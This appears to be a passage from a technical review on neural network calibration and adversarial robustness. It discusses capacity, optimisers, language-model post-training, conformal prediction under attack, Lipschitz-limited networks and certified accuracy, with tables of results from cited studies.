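In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Throughout training, they measured its calibration error and the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. On the training images, the two rose together, peaked at about the same time and then fell. Their average correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights). On test images, it was at least 0.96 for three of the optimisers, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, two newer methods.

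Their explanation uses the score gap g, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. With K classes, they proved that

calibration error ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−g)

The same average limits sharpness, provided that the scores don't change too steeply with the weights. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the calibration error on those images is also at least 1/K of the average, so the error and the average must shrink together. With ten classes and a gap of 10 on every image, the calibration error is at most 9 × e^(−10), or about 0.0004.

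The bound may be useless on test images, because a wrong answer has a negative gap, and a single image with a gap of −10 adds about 22,000 to the sum. A network that fits all its training labels with near-certainty has almost no calibration error on them, so its calibration on the training set is no evidence of its calibration on new images. Training with Muon, for example, produced near-zero error on the training images and severe over-confidence on the test images.

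Morosini and colleagues then trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, each with and without two penalties. One penalised changes in the reported probabilities when an attacker altered the image slightly. The other penalised score gaps that vary steeply with the input.

| Optimiser | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Calibration error, ordinary loss | Calibration error, added penalties |
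|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| SAM | 85.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Every run used the same architecture, images and number of steps, so the fourfold range in the third column comes from the optimiser. This is good evidence that training matters more than the size of the class, though part of the range reflects differences in accuracy. The last column is also consistent with the capacity view, because both penalties discourage the steeper functions in the class. Accuracy was slightly higher with the penalties for every optimiser. Morosini and colleagues tested only small image networks and say that the relation between sharpness and calibration may not be as close elsewhere.

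### Language models before and after post-training

A base language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that are correct.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in free-form answers by asking each question 50 times and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. They ran over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and size made no significant difference to calibration.

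In Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, flexibility helps make confidence reliable. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If we treat each answer as simply right or wrong, the model's average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss on the test questions. They then assume that pre-training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

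The argument concerns loss on new text. It would fail for a network that has memorised its training examples, because such a network can reduce its training loss by becoming over-confident, as the CIFAR-100 networks did. The good calibration of base models therefore suggests that having many parameters isn't enough to cause over-confidence. But base models learn from enormous amounts of text, so a class that is too flexible for its sample could still cause it.

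Post-training often damages this calibration without changing the architecture. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with the ordinary loss were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was much less well calibrated. Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models in their tests were over-confident.

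By contrast, base models that reasoned step by step before answering school mathematics problems became under-confident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the same answer, the measured confidence is 0.6, but that answer is almost always right. The model can't predict its answer before working it out, so the condition for calibration is not met.

Other comparisons also show that post-training can do harm. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version. But post-training does not always do harm. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested the confidence that models expressed in words when answering questions about images. Most were systematically over-confident, but OpenAI's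 o3, a post-trained reasoning model, was well calibrated on every task. All these models were released by 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods partly to the way developers test models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They first consider facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A more flexible class would not help, because there is no pattern to learn. The base model can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over many dates, but any date it produces will probably be wrong.

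Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a developer who selects models by these scores will favour ones that guess.

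They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then gains points on average only if the model's confidence is above t. If t is 0.75, the deduction is 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

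This account explains why models guess, but it explains less well why their probabilities are wrong. A model could give its best guess, add that it is 10% sure, and still get full marks if the guess is right. Right-or-wrong marking neither punishes nor rewards honest confidence, so nothing corrects the probabilities if post-training distorts them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that training improves what developers measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration. It also cites a finding that post-trained models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

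Developers can instead reward honest confidence directly. One way is to deduct from the score the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average deduction is 0.21 if the stated confidence is 0.7 and 0.30 if it is 1. The average deduction is smallest when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right.

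*CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The confidence stated before reasoning should match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, so the method scores it against a group of attempts. The confidence stated afterwards should match the chance that this particular attempt succeeded, so the method scores it against that attempt alone. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct answers and, separately, trains the model so that its attempts agree with one another when they are right but not when they are wrong, without asking for a stated confidence. Both methods change the reward but not the hypothesis class, so any improvement in calibration would come from training.

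### Measuring calibration well enough to settle the question

Some of the disagreement over size may come from how researchers estimate calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 answers, all with confidence close to 0.75, and a researcher sorts them into 100 bins of 100. By chance, the accuracy in a typical bin will differ from 0.75 by a few percentage points. The measured calibration error will be about 0.035, although the true error is zero. With ten bins of 1,000 answers, the measured error will be about 0.011.

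This bias is smaller for accurate models. With confidence and accuracy near 0.95, the same 100 bins would give a bias of about 0.017. Too few bins cause the opposite problem, because over-confidence and under-confidence can cancel within a bin. Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate of their BiT networks looked better or worse calibrated. Their finding that larger models were slightly worse calibrated probably holds, since those models were also more accurate and the bias from small bins would have made them look better calibrated by comparison.

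For squared gaps, the bias has a simple formula. In a bin with m answers,

average of (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + (variance of confidence minus outcome) / m

A researcher can estimate the last term and subtract it. If 70 of 100 answers at confidence 0.75 are right, the measured gap is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. Subtracting the last term, about 0.0021, leaves 0.0004, or a gap of about 0.02. This correction is unreliable for one bin but works better when averaged over many. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided bins by using SmoothECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels with weights that decline gradually with distance. The logistic loss and the squared difference between confidence and outcome also work without bins, but they measure accuracy and calibration together.

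Researchers could avoid most of this noise by using labels drawn from known probabilities. Bai and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a linear model to CIFAR-10 photographs and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities. Drawing labels from a large network's predicted probabilities instead would make the task more realistic, and researchers could compare a model's confidence on each image with the true probability. They could then vary the trained network's width and the number of examples separately, and repeat each combination with several optimisers and stopping times.

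If Bai and colleagues' result for linear models carries over to networks, over-confidence should depend on the ratio of capacity to examples, so doubling both would leave over-confidence about the same. If the random-features result carries over, over-confidence on a fixed sample should peak at the width where the network can just fit every label, and fall at larger widths. If training matters most, changing the optimiser or the stopping time should make more difference than changing the width.

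For language models, the corresponding test would be to give base models of several sizes identical post-training and measure their calibration after each stage. Size made little difference to calibration before post-training. If larger models then lost more calibration than smaller ones, capacity would matter, because a more flexible model can more thoroughly learn whatever the reward favours.

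## Do brittleness and unreliable confidence share a cause?

Ordinary neural networks tend to be both brittle and over-confident, and the simplest explanation is that one fault causes both failures. The main candidate is excess slope, meaning the model's score changes faster than the true relation between inputs and labels warrants. If excess slope were the whole cause, reducing the slope would fix both failures, and it would be impossible to fix only one. A weaker claim is that excess slope contributes to both, but each failure also has causes of its own.

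### How a steep score could cause both failures

In the two-class case, the score is zero on the decision boundary. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of L, it can be no larger than Lr at a distance r from the boundary, so the model's confidence there is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−Lr))

If the score's Lipschitz constant L is 2, an input 0.1 from the boundary has a score of at most 0.2 and a confidence of at most 0.55. With L = 40, the score can reach 4 and the confidence 0.98. Only a steep model can assign near-certain confidence to an input that a small perturbation can flip, so high confidence in a flat model guarantees a wide margin. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that when L is 1, the margin is at least the size of the score. A confidence of 0.98 then implies a margin of at least 3.9.

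Fitting noise can make a model's score too steep. Suppose two training examples of the same class lie 0.2 apart, and one is mislabeled. To fit both labels with 0.99 confidence, the score has to go from 4.6 to −4.6 over that distance, which takes a slope of at least 46. The decision boundary then passes within 0.1 of one of the examples, and the probabilities on both sides are extreme.

### Confidence far from the training data

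Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, argued that an over-confident model is more likely to be vulnerable to attack. They blamed unregularised capacity, which had kept growing while the number and variety of images in common datasets stayed the same. They answered the objection that overfitting should make different models fail on different inputs by arguing that networks trained on the same data in the same way can overfit alike. That reply doesn't explain why attacks also transfer between networks trained on separate data.

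One test of confidence away from the data started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 100 steps to raise a network's confidence in a chosen class. With a good model, either the confidence should stay low or the image should come to look like the class. Well-known networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave 100% confidence to images that were mostly unrecognisable. A small MNIST network with very strong weight decay gave only 35% to 52% confidence, and its images looked like digits. A version with one-bit weights gave 46% to 78%.

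On CIFAR-10, a small network with strong weight decay and adversarial training was about 40% accurate under attack, compared with 46% for a network with over 60 times as many parameters. But it was only 56% accurate on unaltered images, 32 points below the large network. The networks compared differed in size, weight decay and sometimes numerical precision all at once, so the results can't show that capacity was the cause. Some of the networks were certain about noise even though they had been adversarially trained and resisted small changes to real images, which is a counterexample to the idea that brittleness and unreliable confidence have a single cause.

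Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such confidence is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks, a common type whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. A straight line outwards from the origin must therefore eventually enter a region it never leaves. From then on, every class's score changes at a constant rate along the line. In almost every direction one class gains on all the others, so its lead grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

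Dividing the scores by a constant only makes this happen at a greater distance. If the lead grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it is about 10 at a distance of 20, which gives a two-class confidence of 0.99995. Dividing every score by 10 lowers the confidence there to 0.73, but it reaches 0.99995 again at a distance of 200.

Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by a growing constant until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. This limit on pixel values is also why the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs.

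The theorem requires neither excess slope nor a large class. Even a linear classifier with a gentle slope gives near-certain predictions for inputs far enough out. These predictions are over-confident but usually not brittle, because the inputs are a long way from the classifier's boundary.

Hein and colleagues tried a remedy that further supports a shared cause. They trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the worst-case image within a small distance of each one. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on attacked photographs fell from 1.00 to 0.63, even though the networks had never trained on attacked photographs. Test error hardly changed. Lower confidence in a wrong answer is useful, but it doesn't mean the attack failed.

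### Do the two failures occur together?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a connection within individual networks. They estimated the smallest change to each test image that altered the network's answer, then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, average confidence was above accuracy in every group. Calibration error was generally largest for images whose answers were easy to change, and close to zero for those whose answers were hardest to change. However, the ImageNet images whose answers were easiest to change were fairly well calibrated.

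Qin and colleagues used this pattern to improve label smoothing. They gave each robustness group its own target probability for the correct label. After each pass through the data, they lowered the target for any group whose confidence exceeded its accuracy on held-out images. This cut calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.5% to 0.6%, compared with 1.2% when all images shared one adjustable target. On blurred and otherwise damaged images, it cut the error from 16.7% to 6.4%, compared with 9.6% for the shared target. How easily an attack succeeds therefore helps identify where a network is over-confident.

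However, the correlation can be explained without slope. Networks make most of their mistakes near the decision boundary, and a group's over-confidence cannot exceed its error rate. If a network is right about 99% of the images whose predictions are hardest to change, it can be over-confident by at most 0.01 on them, compared with 0.30 on the easiest to change if it is right about 70% of those. A network that was equally certain about every image would show much the same pattern.

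In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained networks from a public ranking with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. They defined over-confidence as the average confidence of wrong answers, and it was consistently lower in the adversarially trained networks, even on unaltered images.

They also tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One ordinary network scored 0.90 on unaltered images but 0.09 under attack, where its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 0.85 on unaltered images and 0.96 under attack.

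The expected calibration errors that Grabinski and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 are harder to accept. On unaltered images, they average 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. But most of the ordinary networks were about 95% accurate and highly confident, which would keep the usual measure below about 0.1. The discrepancy may arise because the paper's definition covers a family of measures, from the average gap between confidence and accuracy to the largest. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust networks are less over-confident, as the paper defines it, but not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered images.

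### Changing one failure without the other

The simplest argument for separate causes is that rescaling a score changes its confidence but not its margins. Suppose a two-class score has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and equals 4 on some input, so the confidence is 0.98 and the guaranteed distance is 2. Dividing every score by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.88, but it also halves the Lipschitz constant, so the guaranteed distance is still 2. The true margin stays the same too, because the boundary doesn't move. (The normalised co-stability of von Berg and colleagues is a ratio of score to slope, so rescaling doesn't affect it either.)

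Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the network's answer to any input, whether or not the input has been attacked. It cut the calibration error of one of Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks from 2.5% to 0.8%. Calibration can therefore improve while brittleness stays the same.

But rescaling can make a network look more robust than it is. Many attacks follow the slope of the loss to find a harmful change. Multiplying a score of 4 by 100 shrinks the slope of the logistic loss to about e^(−400), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found this false robustness in language classifiers. An attacker could remove it by rescaling the scores, so the paper recommends rescaling them in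 every robustness test.

Margins can also change while the confidence stays almost the same. In the earlier example, tilting the boundary cut a typical input's margin by 94% and made the score twenty times as steep. But the confidence rose only from 0.73 to 0.77, because the added slope was in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

A rule can even be perfectly calibrated and completely brittle. In the earlier task with one sturdy feature and one fragile one, doubling the score of the most accurate rule gives the true log-odds of the label. The resulting probabilities are exactly right on unaltered inputs, but the rule is almost always wrong under attack. The rule has no excess capacity and has fitted no noise, so its brittleness comes entirely from the fragile feature.

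Neural networks show the same separation. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them against perturbations of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. One method used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Calibration error |
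|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 93.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Focal loss | 93.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 61.9% | 7.7% |

Focal loss improved calibration without reducing brittleness, while adversarial training reduced brittleness but not calibration error. The last row is consistent with Grabinski and colleagues in that the adversarially trained network was less confident on average, at about 95% compared with 98%. But its accuracy fell by six points and its confidence by only three, so it was more over-confident in the usual sense.

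### Calibration on attacked inputs

Good calibration on ordinary inputs doesn't carry over to attacked ones. In the task with the fragile feature, an attack makes the perfectly calibrated rule assign almost all its probability to the wrong answer. Here brittleness causes the over-confidence. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training doesn't directly address this, because it lowers the worst-case loss without explicitly requiring calibration under perturbation.

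An attacker can also worsen calibration without changing any answers. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines the certified calibration error as the largest expected calibration error that an attacker can cause by moving each input by at most a fixed distance. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.90, and 90 of them are right, so its calibration error is zero. An attacker who knows the labels lowers the confidence of the right answers to 0.89 and raises that of the wrong ones to 0.91. If a bin boundary at 0.90 separates the two groups, confidence now differs from accuracy by 0.11 for the 90 right answers and by 0.91 for the ten wrong ones, so the expected calibration error is 0.19.

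A flat function limits how far any one confidence can move, but here a movement of 0.01 was enough. Withstanding this attack is a very demanding standard, because the attacker sorts the answers by whether they are right, which no natural disturbance would do.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty without relying on the model's probabilities being calibrated. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage, say 90%.

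In the common "split" version, the designer sets aside some labelled examples, say 99, that the model did not train on. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The designer takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}.

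The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) states that the guarantee holds whatever model produced the probabilities. A poor model just gives larger sets. But the 90% is an average, so coverage may be 99% on easy inputs and much lower on hard ones.

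*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a perturbed input is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration data, so the guarantee fails. The attacker has deliberately moved the input up the ranking. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of every correct label by 0.2. The set then contains the correct label only if that label's score was at most 0.5 before the attack. If that holds for three-quarters of inputs, coverage drops from 90% to 75%.

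One remedy is to attack the calibration examples too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) proves that stronger attacks on the calibration data raise coverage on attacked test inputs. If both attacks are the same, the calibration and test examples are exchangeable again. Even if the designer doesn't know how strong the real attack will be, coverage can stay close to its target over a range of strengths. For small attacks, the width of that range is inversely proportional to the slope of the model's probabilities.

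In the image experiments, calibrating with a suitable attack kept coverage between 88% and 92% across a range of test attacks, and adversarially trained networks gave smaller prediction sets. The experiments used a fast one-step attack, and a stronger one could reduce coverage further.

Another approach is to enlarge the sets. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, that the enlarged set for the attacked input should contain every label in the ordinary set for the clean input. If no allowed perturbation can change a probability by more than 0.2, the designer can lower the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1, which restores the 90% guarantee. But the picture above would then get the set {cat, dog, fox}, which is much less useful. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) likewise criticises an early method of this kind for producing sets that are too large.

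A limit on a network's Lipschitz constant also limits how much its probabilities can change when the input is perturbed. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses such limits to calculate how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction sets can fall, for all perturbation sizes at once.

Language models can lose coverage even when the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), models answered once and then again under pressure from their peers' answers. Coverage fell, and calibrating each model separately did not restore it. Initial confidence was a poor guide to how brittle the models were. Gemma and Qwen had similar confidence at first, but Gemma changed 16% of its answers and Qwen changed 76%.

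### A common contributor

The best evidence on a shared cause comes from experiments that change the slope directly. Morosini and colleagues tested the slope penalty from their combined penalties on its own. It lowered calibration error on test images for all four optimisers, for example from 8.1% to 5.3% with SGD and from 6.5% to 4.6% with Muon. This shows that slope affects calibration, but the comparison did not include accuracy under attack.

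Chiron and colleagues measured both failures in networks with different limits on the Lipschitz constant.

| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | −23.0 points |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | −13.5 points |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | −3.2 points |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | +1.5 points |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | +5.5 points |

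As the limit rose from 4 to 128, accuracy under attack fell by 19 points and the networks went from under-confident to over-confident. Slope therefore contributes to both failures. But of the limits in the table, 4 gave the most robust network and 32 the best calibrated. A network with a limit of 16 was too steep for the best robustness and too flat for good calibration, so "excess slope" means a different amount of slope for each failure. The best limit for robustness would probably also change with the size of the attack.

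The evidence supports a shared contributor to brittleness and unreliable confidence, but not a single shared cause. When a model is far too steep, limiting its slope can help with both. A designer still has to measure each separately, because a well-calibrated model can be brittle if it relies on fragile features, and a robust model can be over-confident if its scores are badly scaled.

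## How far capacity control repairs the two failures

Restricting a network can make it less brittle, but only to a degree, and it often reduces accuracy somewhat. Unreliable confidence is much easier to repair, because a designer can correct the reported probabilities after training without changing the network. However, this correction works only while the conditions of use stay the same.

### Weight decay

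Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Each training step shrinks every weight by a small proportion, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. Weight decay alone does not stop attacks, since adversarial examples fooled linear classifiers trained with several strengths of the penalty. The penalty matters more in adversarial training.

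Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the three most common strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, differed by up to a factor of five in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, a slightly different strength could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7%. Networks with weaker weight decay learned faster but overfitted more, and the strongest of the three settings gave the best robustness. With several less common activation functions, however, that setting made the network much worse.

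A well-chosen penalty can make a model more robust without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) compared a fixed penalty with one whose strength adapts during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive penalty raised accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 49.5% and accuracy on unaltered images from 86.5% to 87.1%. Calibration conflicts more with accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that calibration was best at a much stronger penalty than accuracy was, so a designer who relies on weight decay alone has to sacrifice some of either calibration or accuracy.

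Weight decay also controls slope only loosely. A linear layer can stretch a change in its input by at most its largest singular value, but weight decay penalizes the sum of the layer's squared weights, which equals the sum of all its squared singular values. A layer that passes 1,000 inputs through unchanged has 1,000 singular values of 1, so its sum is 1,000. A layer with one singular value of about 31.6 and 999 of zero has the same sum, but it can make a perturbation 31.6 times larger.

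### Early stopping

Early stopping doesn't change the hypothesis class, but it limits training to the functions it can reach in a given number of steps. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed how this affects confidence when the labels are noisy and follow a logistic model. With at least as many features as examples, training can separate the sample, so the weights grow without limit. The reported probabilities then provably stay wrong by a fixed average amount, however large the sample. If training stops at the right step, they approach the true probabilities as the sample grows.

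Early stopping also improves accuracy. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping needs polynomially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while any method that interpolates needs at least exponentially many.

The result also connects early stopping to weight decay. Each stopping time has a matching penalty strength, and the weight vectors they produce differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The match is fairly loose, so the two methods can still give noticeably different confidence. The right stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which nobody knows, so in practice designers choose it with held-out data.

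Early stopping has a large effect on robust error in adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) compares the best epoch with the last.

| Images | Robust error at the best epoch | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, or 4 on ImageNet. The errors given for the best epoch are slightly too low, because that epoch was chosen for having the lowest error on the test images. Even so, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping did as well on CIFAR-10 as TRADES, a newer method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. No other remedy that Rice and colleagues tried, including penalties on the weights, did better on its own than early stopping.

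Changing the size of the network did not prevent the late rise in robust error. Under the simplest version of the capacity view, a small enough network should have avoided it. The result fits better with the idea that effective capacity grows as training continues.

The best epoch for robustness may not be the best one for calibration, or even for ordinary loss. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error, which the best possible correction of the reported probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The two usually reach their lowest points at different epochs.

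| Epoch | Confidence | Share right | Loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.90 | 80% | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Later | 0.99 | 82% | 0.177 | 0.148 |

A designer who stops training at the lowest loss would pick the earlier epoch, although the later one is better once its confidence is corrected. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the epoch by its held-out loss after temperature scaling. Doing so lowered the test loss of two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, but the results on small ones were noisier. They did not measure robust error, so a designer would have to check it separately.

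### Pruning

Pruning sets many of a trained network's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, and often trains the rest a little longer. The pruned network looks like a member of a much smaller hypothesis class. But the designer saw the data before choosing which weights to keep, so a fair measure of capacity has to account for that choice.

Suppose pruning keeps 100,000 of a network's million weights and stores each in 8 bits. Recording which weights remain takes about 470,000 bits, and storing their values takes another 800,000. With 50,000 examples, the bound based on description length gives no guarantee for descriptions longer than roughly 144,000 bits, and the pruned network's description is still far longer than that.

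Pruning doesn't limit slope either. If one path through a network multiplies an input by 3 and another multiplies it by −2, the slope is 1, and removing the path with the smaller weight raises it to 3. Pruning could reduce brittleness if it removed the weights that fit noise. But if the pruned network still fits noise, its minimum slope is higher than the full network's, by the law of robustness. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect pruning alone to repair either failure, and a designer should measure accuracy, robust error and calibration again after pruning.

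### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz limit restricts slope directly. A chain of layers can stretch a perturbation by at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each can stretch it by a factor of up to 1,024. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network.

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value. This brings the layer's Lipschitz constant down to about 1, but the smaller singular values can still be far below 1. If ten successive layers each halve a useful pattern, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size by the output, and the scores may be too flat to separate the classes. Most recent designs therefore use orthogonal layers, whose singular values all equal 1, so each linear layer preserves the size of every change.

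*Lipschitz Thinking* describes three ways to train layers with orthogonal weight matrices. The first adds a penalty that pushes the matrices towards orthogonality, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. The second uses a formula to convert any matrix of unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal one. The third restricts each training update so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

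If a model's Lipschitz constant L is known, we can certify an answer, meaning prove that no perturbation up to some size can change it. L limits how fast the gap between the two highest scores can shrink as the input changes, so the answer is safe up to a distance of that gap divided by (√2 × L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. One has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits the slope of its scores, and its answer is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.24. The other is an ordinary network with a score gap of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 to the photograph reduces that gap to zero. A large gap therefore guarantees a stable answer only if the slope is limited. Because limiting the slope helps little when the gaps are tiny, networks with limited slopes are trained with a loss that rewards wide gaps.

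### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guaranteed distance of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares its network with earlier ones, including BRONet, a leading 2025 design. The table gives results for ε = 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Test images | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
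|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The guarantees cover very small changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a Euclidean distance of 0.14 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one brightness level. The attacks in Rice and colleagues' experiments change each number by up to 8 levels, which can move an image a distance of 1.74, about 12 times as far. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's accuracy is 41.0% without an attack, and its certified accuracy at a distance of 1 is only 22.4%.

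These networks also show that limiting slope is different from limiting the number of parameters. When Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide, its certified accuracy at a distance of 1 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. The version in the ImageNet rows of the table has 2 billion parameters. On the small CIFAR images, enlarging the network further without extra data improved ordinary accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, and adding generated images solved the problem. The best results therefore come from a large network with a strict limit on its slope and plenty of data, which is roughly what supporters of either the capacity view or its rival would recommend.

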